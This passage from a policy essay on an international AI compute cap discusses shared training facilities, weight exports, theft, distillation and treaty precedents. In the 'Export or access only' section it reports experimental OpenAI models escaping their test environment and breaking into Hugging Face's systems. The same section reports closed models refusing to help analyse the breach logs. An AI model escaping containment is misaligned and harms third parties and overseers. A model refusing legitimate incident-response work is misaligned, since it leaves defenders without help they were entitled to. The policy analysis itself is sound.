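The government to worry about may not be the host's. Anthropic had to comply because it is an American company, regardless of where its customers were. If a contractor from A operates the facility in H, A's government might be the one that can give the order, and the compute should be attributed to A. Whether the operator would obey the order matters more than whether the order would be lawful. In June, Anthropic complied at once even though the Commerce Department's powers were open to question.

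RUSI expects a stronger push for national models among some allies after the episode, and mentions a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" one. Under a global cap, states that trusted each other's guarantees could save quota by sharing one model instead of each training their own.

### Uranium plants with foreign shareholders

States have shared uranium enrichment plants on similar terms since the 1970s. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs, so the countries that know how to do it prefer to sell the service without sharing the technology.

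France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build an enrichment plant in southern France. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10% share through a joint company with France. Iran also lent about $1 billion for construction. After the 1979 revolution, the new government stopped its payments and cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme. When it later asked for enriched uranium from the plant, France refused. The two governments settled the loan dispute in 1991. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any of the uranium.

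Eurodif is evidence that a shareholder with no plant of its own can do little once the host government objects, except ask for its money back. It is only weak evidence that hosts abandon partners who pay on time, because Iran had broken its own commitments first. Iranian officials have often cited the experience as a reason for enriching uranium at home, and a state cut off from a shared model might react the same way.

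The International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia has clearer terms. Its foreign members can buy enrichment services but have no access to the Russian technology. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the centre in 2007, and Ukraine and Armenia joined later. The three foreign members took 10% each. Russia also set aside a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for states that lose their supplies for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides when a state qualifies, and Russia promised in advance to issue the export licences.

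That promise deals with the problem that arose in June 2026, because the host gives up its discretion before anyone needs the fuel. It helps less when the host is the enemy. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel, and its share in Angarsk was of no use.

Fuel also has an advantage over access to a model, because a power company can store enough fuel for a year or more and look for another supplier in the meantime. Users can't store a model's future answers. The nearest equivalent to a fuel stock would be a copy of the weights, which, unlike fuel, doesn't run out. A host that hands over a copy as a precaution permanently gives up control of the model, so it will be more reluctant to do so than Russia was to hand over its uranium.

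### Making access dependable

Treaty immunity is the obvious remedy. Governments often promise not to enter the buildings or seize the records of international organisations they host, as France and Switzerland have done for the physics laboratory CERN. The pooled facility would need a wider promise, because the June order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order in H would lock out the engineers from A, B and D, and the facility might not be able to run even if nobody touched its servers. H would have to exempt the facility's staff and members from its export controls in advance. If the operator were a contractor from A, A would have to make the same promise.

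H must be able to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, so complete immunity would go too far. The treaty could list the grounds for suspension, require notice to the members, and end any suspension after, say, fourteen days unless the board confirms it. These are roughly the protections that Spencer Fane found missing from Lutnick's letter.

It could also require that every suspension apply to H's own users, since a host has less reason to prolong an order that hurts them too. American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which presumably gave the government a reason to settle quickly, and the model was back after 18 days. American organisations got Mythos 5 first, and the EU's agency got it more than two months later. The comparison is loose, because Brussels was still negotiating for access when the order came.

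Cryptography could help enforce equal treatment. With blind signatures, which David Chaum developed in the early 1980s, a member's computer creates a random number and disguises it. The facility signs the disguised number and deducts one query from the member's allowance. The member then removes the disguise and is left with a token, which is a number the facility has never seen together with the facility's valid signature. When the member uses the token, the facility can check that it is genuine but can't tell whose it is. H could refuse all queries but would find it hard to refuse only D's. It could still block traffic at its border, so the members would need a relay inside H that serves everybody. Anonymous queries would also make misuse harder to trace, which might be unacceptable for a model with Mythos 5's abilities.

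A second site in another member state would probably protect access better than any promise. The facility would keep an encrypted copy of the weights there, with enough chips to run it. If H closed the first site, the other three members could start the second using their parts of a split key, without H's. Ten thousand H100s, a tenth of the main centre, could handle about 250 million queries a day by the earlier estimate. The copy would require no extra training, and no state could decrypt it alone, so the charge would stay with the reserve. The IAEA has a similar safeguard for nuclear fuel. It owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium stored in Kazakhstan, which mines a lot of uranium but has no large enrichment industry.

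The second site must be outside the control of the authority that closed the first. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that while the EU was waiting for Mythos, a Commission spokesman said it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. That was useful, but OpenAI is also an American company, and government concerns had just forced it to release its next model in stages. Two sites run by the same contractor would have the same weakness.

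The members could go further and agree that everyone receives the weights if H cuts off access, much as software customers sometimes arrange to get the source code if the supplier goes out of business. H would then lose its advantage if it tried to exploit it. However, D might misuse the model on purpose so that H suspends its access, then claim the weights. H could also help stage a cut-off, so that all four members got copies while the training remained charged to the reserve.

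To prevent that, the treaty would have to move the charge to national quotas when the files are distributed. An equal split among four holders would charge each of them 0.375 units, three quarters of D's quota, because of something H did. Charging H for all 1.5 units would be fairer and would also discourage H from staging a cut-off. Even then, a political quarrel would have put more unprotected copies of a powerful model into the world, so the sealed second site seems the better choice for a model with dangerous abilities.

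A host that is ready to leave the treaty can ignore all these clauses, and it might be able to pressure the second site too. The members would then have to rely on the quotas they saved by using the reserve. D still has its 0.5 units, enough to match the lost model about a year later if methods keep improving at the estimated rate. D would also need about 10,000 H100s for two months and people who know how to use them, so it should have some of its own engineers at the facility.

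## Weights exported to member states

The facility could also give members the weights themselves. In Belfield's proposed allied project, users in member countries could query one central model, or the project could send the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each country. These licensees could adapt the model and sell access to it at home, with shorter delays than from a distant data centre. Under a similar plan, AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a consortium would build one base model and each participant would run its own version.

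Handing over the weights is easy. The 1.5-unit model in the example has roughly a trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, the file is one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes less than half an hour to send at ten gigabits per second. The facility would encrypt the file for the recipient, send it and record the date. The recipient would decrypt it and could then run the model on its own chips, or copy the file again for the price of another drive.

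If a member state receives an encrypted copy of the weights that needs a new key every month, it doesn't control them, and the training compute stays attributed to the reserve. The attribution changes only when a member receives an unencrypted copy, which it can use without anyone's further consent.

Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations. In both cases, inspectors would have to stop recipients from passing on the fuel or weights. But the plant no longer has the fuel it shipped, whereas A, B, D and the facility would each have a complete copy of the model.

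The facility also can't hand out copies in proportion to what members paid, because a member that paid a tenth of the costs can't receive a tenth of a working model. Abecassis and colleagues suggest giving each member licensing rights and access in proportion to its contribution, which is practical for machine time. The facility could write limits on use into the licence, but D could ignore them.

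### Three ways to divide the charge

Suppose A, B and D take plain copies, while H keeps using the model through the facility. Let T be the run's compute (here 1.5), n the number of states that receive copies (3), q a recipient's quota, and Q the sum of all the recipients' quotas (3.5).

| Recipient | Quota | Full charge: T | Equal split: T/n | Split by quota: T × q/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 2 | 1.5 (75% of quota) | 0.5 (25%) | 0.86 (43%) |
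| Member B | 1 | 1.5 (150%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0.43 (43%) |
| Member D | 0.5 | 1.5 (300%) | 0.5 (100%) | 0.21 (43%) |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The full charge follows most literally from the argument for the control rule. D ends up with the same model as if it had trained it alone, so one could argue that D should be charged the same 1.5 units. But B and D don't have that much quota, so in practice only A could take a copy. Training with the others would save A money but no quota. This might be acceptable in a treaty meant to keep the best models in very few hands, though forbidding exports to small states would achieve the same result more openly.

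An equal split adds up correctly, but D would use its whole allowance for the year on one copy. The result also depends on what counts as one recipient. If B and D joined the treaty as a single party, much as EU members do in fisheries organisations, there would be two recipients, each charged 0.75 units. B and D together would be charged a quarter of a unit less, and A would be charged a quarter of a unit more.

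A split by quota takes the same fraction from every member, and B and D together bear 0.64 units whether or not they merge. A might object that it gives up four times as much as D for an identical file. A possible reply is that a larger state probably has more chips to run the model on and more uses for it, but the split is fair only if quotas roughly follow the size of the members' economies. For small members, the quota split is clearly the best of the three formulas.

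Both ways of splitting the charge reward members for spreading the model. If H also takes a copy, Q rises to 6.5 and D's charge falls from 0.21 to 0.12 units. A, B and D would therefore welcome H, and then perhaps any friendly state that applied. Total training worldwide would stay within the cap, but more and more governments would hold the model. A treaty that splits the charge should probably also limit the number of plain copies.

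The opposite problem arises if D is the only member that wants a copy. Both splits would attribute all 1.5 units to D, even though H, A and B still use the model at the facility. One solution is to include the reserve in the split as if it were a recipient with a quota of 2 units. D would then be attributed 0.3 units and the reserve 1.2. This seems fair as long as the facility keeps serving everybody, but it also lets a large state get a private copy while being attributed rather little compute. A could have the only exported copy and be attributed 0.75 units, half of what it would need to train the model at home.

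### Refunding the reserve

Before the export, the run uses 1.5 of the reserve's 2 units. If A, B and D then accept charges totaling 1.5 units and nothing else changes, the run is counted twice. The world stays within the cap but can train only 8.5 units that year instead of 10. The treaty should therefore return to the reserve the units that the recipients are charged.

Let r be the refund and G the total unused quota that the recipients give up. The export changes the training the world may do in the year from 10 units to 10 − G + r. The total therefore stays within the cap only if r is no larger than G.

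Recipients can give up only unused quota. Suppose the handover takes place in November, when D has used 0.4 of its 0.5 units. The split by quota requires D to give up 0.21 units, but it has only 0.1 left, so the three recipients together give up 1.39. If the facility got back the full 1.5 and every party then used what it had left, the world's training would total 10.11 units. The facility should therefore get 1.39 units in November and the other 0.11 in January, when D has a new quota to take them from.

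The refund also shouldn't exceed T, since the reserve never used more than that. Under the full charge, even if the treaty let B and D take copies in return for everything they had, A, B and D would give up 3 units and the reserve would recover 1.5, so 1.5 units of permitted training would be lost.

With a full refund, the facility can train another 1.5-unit model in the same year. H gains the most, because it took no copy, gave up no quota and can use the new model too. It would therefore have a good reason to vote for exports. States outside the facility are no worse off in the accounts, since the members' quotas and the reserve still add up to 8.5 units. If those states worry about the extra copies, they could ask for a smaller refund. At 80%, for example, each export of this model would reduce the members' training by 0.3 units in total.

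### Latecomers and old models

Members may want copies at different times. Suppose A and B take theirs first, with charges of 1 unit and 0.5, and D asks for one a few months later. The new split charges D 0.21 units. The reserve has already been refunded, so D's units should go to the earlier recipients, 0.14 to A and 0.07 to B. This also works if D waits until the next year, because D gives up part of its new quota, A and B together add the same amount to theirs, and the world's total for that year doesn't change.

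By then, however, the model is worth less. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, D could match it after two years by training its own model with 0.17 units of compute, less than the 0.21 units that would be attributed to it for the copy. D might then train its own, which would waste chips and electricity on duplicating an existing model.

The charge for latecomers should therefore fall at the same rate, to 0.07 units after one year and 0.02 after two. The accounts still balance, because the discount only changes how much A and B get back. D would have a reason to wait and use the model through the facility in the meantime, but that seems harmless because a year-old model also worries D's rivals less. However, the factor of three is only an estimate, and if methods improve more slowly than the treaty assumes, states that wait will be charged too little for their copies.

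The treaty could instead charge every holder for each year it keeps the weights. This might appeal to governments that care about what a rival can do today rather than what it trained last year. But the same training compute would then reduce a holder's permitted training every year. If A, B and D took a new 1.5-unit model every year and kept the old ones, A's yearly charge would rise by 0.86 units each year and exceed its whole quota in the third. If the charge for each model fell by two-thirds with each year of age, A's yearly total would level off at about 1.29 units, still 50% more than its share of the year's new training.

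A yearly charge would also give A a strong reason to declare that it had deleted its old models. A single charge at the handover avoids that problem and is easier to reconcile with the cap.

### Deletion and theft

Nobody can currently prove that such a declaration is true. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. During training, developers usually keep many copies of a model's weights on different machines and save many intermediate versions. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole process might not be enough, because someone could have extracted the weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider.

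A state should therefore get no quota back for deleting or returning its copy. If B could take the model in January and recover its 0.43 units by deleting it in December, other members would do the same every year, and some would secretly keep a copy. Even a state that did delete every copy should get nothing back, because the compute has already been used. If B got 0.43 units back and no other member gave up the same amount, the world could use 10.43 units of training compute.

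Theft is harder to judge because there is little public evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025, although attackers had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and their own employees, while others have made no public promise. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from a study by Nevo and others. When he wrote, AI companies did not reach the third level, which should stop criminals and insiders. Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

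Every export creates another site from which the weights can be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance of succeeding at any one site in a year. With four independent sites, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The real risk could be higher, because a competent thief will look for the weakest site. D may have less money and fewer experts than A to protect its copy, which is identical to A's.

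*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief can reproduce a model's abilities without doing the research, and that a country could lose years of technological advantage this way. If inspectors can show that a state has stolen weights, the control rule applies to it as it does to any other holder. The full 1.5 units should count against the state's quota, rather than a share, because otherwise stealing a copy would use no more quota than asking for one.

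The victims of a theft should get none of their allowance back. If D recovered its 0.21 units whenever another state stole its copy of the weights, it might let an ally steal them. Without refunds, the thief's allowance would shrink and no other state's would grow, so the world would train a little less that year.

In most cases, nobody will be able to prove who has the stolen file, or the thief will belong to a state outside the treaty. The existing charges would then have to stay unchanged. If the theft succeeded because D ignored the agreed security rules, the facility could refuse to send D more copies. That seems better than a penalty in compute, since a 1.5-unit penalty would cancel three years of D's training.

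### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The closest precedent for counting training compute against the state that receives the weights is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its strictest rules apply to the chemicals on its first list, Schedule 1. *Controlled Chemicals*, published by the convention's inspection body, the OPCW, explains that these are substances that people have used as weapons or easily could, and that they have very few peaceful uses. States may keep small amounts for research, medicine and protection against attacks.

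Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, bars a state from holding more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time. It also bars a state from acquiring more than one tonne in a year "through production, withdrawal from chemical weapons stocks and transfer". A state that makes 600 kilograms and imports 500 in one year therefore breaks the yearly limit, although it produced much less than a tonne. The OPCW's summary describes the yearly limit as one on production, but the annex clearly includes imports too.

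The control rule closely resembles the way limits on chemicals apply to states. Chemicals that a state receives count towards its limit just as chemicals it makes do, regardless of who owned the foreign laboratory or paid for the work. A state therefore can't get around its limit by having another state produce the chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on transfers would also suit model weights. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party to the convention and only for the permitted purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, and after the end of the year they must declare the quantity, the recipient and the purpose. The recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third state. The 30-day wait does not apply to transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes.

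For weights, the 30 days would give the treaty's registry time to check that the recipient has enough unused quota. Very small models could be exempt, like the milligrams of saxitoxin. The ban on passing transfers on to other states would matter even more for weights than it does for chemicals. It would require any other state that wanted the model to ask the facility and accept a charge of its own. Without the ban, D could give up 0.21 units for a copy and then supply any number of other states.

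The precedent is less helpful for dividing a charge. The convention sometimes counts the same chemicals twice, since 500 kilograms made in one country and shipped to another count towards the yearly limits of both. That does no harm, because each state has its own one-tonne limit rather than a share of a world total. Under a global cap on compute, counting a run twice would waste permitted training unless the extra charge was refunded.

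Chemicals also obey the conservation of mass. Under the annex, the main production facility in each country must declare how much it made, used, received, shipped and had left. If it made 500 kilograms and shipped 300, inspectors should find 200 in the store, or less if the staff used some. If three buyers split the 300 kilograms equally, each gets 100, which counts against its limit. But when a facility sends a model's weights to three states, each state gets the whole model and the facility keeps its own copy.

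For the same reason, the limit on holdings has no good equivalent for model weights. A state with too much nerve agent can destroy some in front of inspectors. A treaty could limit how much training compute went into the models a state keeps, perhaps counting older models for less, but a state that reached the limit would have no convincing way to get below it.

### Publishing the weights

Models whose weights are published need their own rule. Every state can download the weights, so on a literal reading every state controls the model. A split by quota would then use up about 19% of each state's quota. The states outside the facility would lose 0.28 units because of a model they may not have wanted. If A had trained the model, A would bear only 0.375 units, and it could use up its rivals' allowances by publishing a series of large models.

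Charging no state for published weights, on the ground that publication gives none an advantage over the others, would let A train as many open models as it liked without using any quota. A could also train a model in January, keep it private until December and then publish it to get its 1.5 units back.

Charging the state that releases the model would prevent both. A would be charged 1.5 units whether or not it published. It might still publish less than it does today, because it would hesitate to use so much scarce quota on a model that its rivals could get without using any. If D published its copy of the facility's model, the charges on A, B and D should stay the same. Otherwise, all three would have a reason to publish or to let one of them do it.

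The facility reserve could cover the compute for models that the parties want everyone to have. This would be fairer to outside states, whose quotas are smaller because of the reserve, since they would get the models in return. The EU's gigafactory regulation contains a similar idea. The EU gives machine time to open frontier projects, and the Council of the European Union allows member states to add their own. If compute counted against the quota of whoever funded it, those states would use scarce allowance on models that American and Chinese companies could download the same day.

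Members would try to charge their own training to the reserve, for example by offering to publish a model they no longer needed in exchange for getting their quota back. To prevent that, the facility's board should approve a run as open before it begins, and the facility should publish the weights soon after it ends. The state that releases any other model would bear the charge for it.

Quotas can't settle whether a model should be public at all. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues that public weights let countries own their AI instead of renting it, and let outsiders test safety claims themselves. He works for Reflection, a company that supports open weights. He accepts that nobody can recall a model after its release, but thinks the right question is how much new capability the release adds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting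 open models deals with only part of the problem, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models too.

A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can close an abusive account, but inspectors might not even notice somebody misusing a published model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a trillion weights at one byte per weight. A group with that much money could therefore run the 1.5-unit model without breaking the rule. If the model was good at breaking into computer systems, this would be a strong reason not to publish it.

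### Export or access only

A plain copy of the weights mainly lets a member keep using the model if it loses access to the hosted version. D could have kept using its copy during an order like that of June 2026. An incident a month later showed that users can also lose access without a government order. Kostanyan recounts that experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because the logs looked like hacking, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model.

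Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that after the breach, Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an emergency. That supports having a copy, though not necessarily of the best model, since a free one was good enough in this case. But states may not always be able to count on free models. The leading ones are mostly Chinese, and Axios also reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open models.

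To be independent, a state needs computing power as well as weights. Abecassis and colleagues point out that, in practice, this computing power comes from American-produced chips. If the United States stopped selling chips to D, the ones D already has would keep working, but D would find it hard to replace them.

The main drawback of export, at least for a dangerous model, is probably that it spreads the capability, rather than its effect on the quota. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring how people use a model requires watching every running copy. This may be possible only if the weights are kept in a few very secure places. If member states have only access to a model, the facility can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. After an export, each recipient decides for itself whether to stop using the model, and governments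 may well disagree about how dangerous it is.

For a small member, the best combination might be access to the newest model and a plain copy of an older one. A copy of this year's model uses 43% of D's quota. If D waits a year and the discount applies, the copy uses 0.07 units, or 14%. The older copy would be enough for emergencies, and D would keep most of its quota for training models in its own language or for its own agencies. A state that seriously expected its partners to cut it off would want a copy of the newest model immediately, but perhaps it should not be in a joint project with them.

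Export suits a large member better. A gives up 0.86 units, keeps 1.14 for its own training, and saves 0.64 compared with training the model alone. It probably has enough chips to make good use of the copy, and its armed forces probably don't want to send their queries to another country. But A has the most to lose if B or D guards its copy badly. It would presumably prefer to have a copy itself while the others get only access, but they would have little reason to agree.

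H, the host, needs a copy least, because the model already runs on its territory. Exports weaken its position, since it can no longer pressure A, B and D by threatening to cut them off. In return, H could avoid the 1.5-unit charge without giving up authority over its own territory. The whole run should count against H's quota if H could shut the others out and keep using the model itself, but partners with their own copies can't lose the model that way.

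A method for training models jointly over the internet might offer some of the benefits of both arrangements. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a network that several participants split between them, so that nobody has all the weights. In a simplified version, one participant's part ends by multiplying the data by a matrix W, and the next part begins by multiplying the result by a matrix V. From time to time, the system picks a random invertible matrix M and replaces W with MW and V with VM⁻¹. The product is still VW, so the model gives the same answers. But if a participant saves its own part today and obtains another part next week, the two won't work together.

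In tests on models with billions of weights, up to 10,000 such changes did not affect performance. Training mismatched parts to work together again took about as much compute as training the whole model from scratch. H, A, B and D could each keep part of a trillion-weight model on their own territory if the method also works at that size. The charge would then stay with the reserve, because none of them could run the model alone.

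The four members could still assemble a complete copy if they all saved their parts at the same moment, so the treaty would have to treat that as an export. The method is also worse for continuity than an ordinary shared facility. Every query has to pass through all the parts, so any member could stop the model for everyone by switching off its own part, unless another member had a current duplicate of it.

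## Models derived from the facility's weights

A member can use the facility's model to make another model. If the accounts counted only the original weight files, a member could keep a slightly altered copy, or a smaller model trained on the original's outputs, and have almost no training compute attributed to it. But if the accounts attributed the original's full training compute to every such model, the recorded total would soon far exceed the training the chips had done.

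### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights. Suppose B has a plain copy of the 1.5-unit model and trains it on another million tokens. This takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or a few seconds on a thousand H100s, and changes most of the trillion weights slightly. The new file no longer matches the facility's, although the model behaves almost exactly as before. B could give it to another state and claim it as its own work. In a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly says that open models are far harder to trace than equipment once somebody has adapted and renamed them.

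A developer can distill a model without having its weights. The developer sends this "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. The student has its own weights, usually fewer than the teacher has.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A developer who has the teacher's weights can read these probabilities, p(w), and adjust the student's probabilities, s(w), to minimize −Σ p(w) log s(w). A developer who can query the teacher but doesn't have its weights usually sees only the token the teacher chose, and so sets p to 1 for that token and 0 for all others. This loses information, but training on more answers can partly make up for it.

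If B distils the facility's model, B clearly controls the student model but not the teacher. The test for control therefore can't determine how much compute to attribute to the student.

### Counting everything that contributed

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes the most inclusive way to count this compute. His method counts every earlier computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including doubtful cases. If some of the training data came from another AI model, the method also counts that model's training, and so on back. It stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

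The compute attributed to a fine-tuned model therefore includes its parent's compute, plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. The compute attributed to a distilled model includes its teacher's compute as well as its own. The exception for discarded trial models applies only when people decide to discard them, so it may cover fewer models as AI systems take over more of the research.

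Suppose B has access only and trains a student with 0.05 units of its own compute. That is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3 took. If only new compute counts, the student counts as 0.05 units against B's quota. Under Aguirre's method it counts as 1.55 units, which is more than the whole quota, so B couldn't train it.

Aguirre designed the method for a limit on each model, and it works well for that purpose. Without it, a developer could stay under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP by training a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and then fine-tuning it with another 9 × 10^26. The method can count the same teacher model's compute toward two student models without harm, because nobody adds the students' totals together.

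A quota adds together the compute recorded for each model. If k states each use d units to distil a model that took T units to train, the chips perform T + kd units in total. Full inheritance records T + k(T + d), which is kT too high. With four members and a 1.5-unit teacher, the excess is 6 units, more than half of the world's cap. The excess would be larger if B replaced its student every month and the teacher's compute were counted again each time.

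The treaty could charge each state only once per teacher model and refund the reserve, as it would for exported copies. But the reserve used 1.5 units for the original run, so a refund could offset only one full inheritance charge.

### The European threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the related question of who is responsible for a modified model. They treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects that much training to change the model's abilities or risks significantly. It set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

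The guidelines are not binding, and few modifications currently reach the threshold. Even when one does, the new provider has to document only its own changes, according to the European Commission.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For the most advanced models, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A modifier of the 1.5-unit model would face a threshold of 0.5 units if the facility disclosed its compute, but only 0.033 units if the facility kept it secret. Fine-tuning with 0.05 units would exceed only the second threshold.

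The one-third threshold would work badly as a rule for quotas. If the parent model's compute counted only above the threshold, a state that fine-tuned the model with 0.49 units would have 0.49 units counted against its quota, while a state that used 0.51 would have 2.01 counted, more than A's whole quota. The rule would count none of the parent's compute for a nearly identical copy and all of it for a heavily modified model. That makes sense in a safety law, where the question is whether the modifier created new risks. But a quota should depend on how much capability the state received, and a state with a nearly identical copy received almost all of the parent's capability.

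The guidelines' annex draws a more useful distinction in how to count compute towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which the EU presumes that a model is among the most advanced. A provider that builds on existing weights must include the compute that went into them, but need not include the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation.

A treaty could adopt both parts. Any model that began as the facility's weights would count as the facility's model, however much it had been changed. The treaty would assign a state that received B's altered copy the same compute as if it had received the original, under whatever formula the treaty uses to divide that compute, plus the compute for any further training the state did. B would already have been assigned compute for its copy, so new versions would add only their new compute.

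If a student is trained only on answers, B's total would include the compute for training the student and for generating the answers. The annex requires providers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Publicly accessible data is exempt, so B could try to avoid counting the answers by first posting them on an obscure website, but this would reduce its total very little. At the 8 × 10^14 FLOP per query used earlier, generating 16 million answers takes about 0.00013 units, and even answers a hundred times longer would take only 0.013.

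### New York's abandoned clause

The New York State Assembly version of the RAISE bill, as first introduced, covered every model distilled from a frontier model. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), covered a distilled model only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. That cost included only the final training run, at average American cloud prices.

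Training B's student would take about 1.4 million H100-hours, so it would cost more than $5 million only if each hour cost more than about $3.57. A limit in dollars allows more training each year as computing gets cheaper, so a treaty would do better to set the limit in operations.

The bill's definition of distillation was also narrow, covering "supervised learning" in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The definition would exclude a student model at least as large as its teacher. Arguably, it would also exclude a student that learned only to write code, or one whose developer used the teacher to grade its answers during reinforcement learning.

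The 2026 amendment dropped this clause and the rule on buyers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment also removed the cost thresholds for models. The final law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, twenty times what B's student used.

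As in California, fine-tuning counts towards that total. The amended New York State Senate text adds the original run to any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether the original run counts if somebody else did it. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

### Charging part of the teacher's compute

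A treaty could also charge a student for part of its teacher's compute. The table compares a one-tenth share with the other rules. The totals assume that H, A, B and D each train a 0.05-unit student, and they include the 1.5 units already charged to the reserve. The chips have actually performed 1.7 units of compute.

| Compute counted for a student | B's charge | Total in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
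| New compute only | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Teacher's compute added only if new compute exceeds a third of it | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| A tenth of the teacher's compute added | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| All of the teacher's compute added | 1.55 | 7.7 |

With a share of one tenth, the treaty could refund 0.15 units to the reserve for each student, which would bring the total back to 1.7. The refunds would reach 1.5 units only after ten states had trained students. D would give up 40% of its quota for its student, which is a lot for a small model but much less than 310%.

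The share is hard to choose. Ideally it would match the compute that B saved by using the teacher. If B would have needed 0.3 units to train an equally good model without the teacher, it saved 0.25 units, or a sixth of the teacher's compute. To measure this, inspectors would have to test the student and estimate what B's own methods could have achieved, and B would want the student to do badly on the test. In practice, governments would probably negotiate one share for all students, which would be too high for some and too low for others.

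### What companies have taken through access

The best public evidence of distillation through access is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

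Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The requests mainly involved programming, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. New York's definition might have excluded the grading, because it covered only supervised learning.

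*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It reports that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

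Members of a pooled facility wouldn't need fraudulent accounts. By the earlier estimate, D's share of the machine time alone would cover 250 million queries a day, so D could collect 16 million answers in about an hour and a half. A query limit low enough to prevent distillation would make the shared model useless for most other purposes.

### How much distillation explains

Nobody has settled how much these campaigns contributed to Chinese progress. Anthropic says that the three developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that much of China's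 apparent progress depends on extraction. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China has dismissed the American claims.

There is fairly strong evidence that the companies collected answers on a large scale. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It is harder to tell how much the answers helped. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released the original versions of both. At best, the list refers partly to later versions.

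The amount of extracted data doesn't decide the matter either, because a small set of very good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning or programming when developers use it late in training. One small model in the European Commission's annex trained on 36 trillion tokens, so even a hundred billion extracted tokens would be less than 0.3% of that total.

The companies also did a lot of training themselves. Even MiniMax, which conducted about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, spent $141 million on its own research compute. Distillation probably helped these developers catch up faster in particular skills, without replacing most of their own training. Comparing the same model trained with and without the extracted answers would provide much better evidence, but only the developers could easily do that.

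### Should access stay free of charge?

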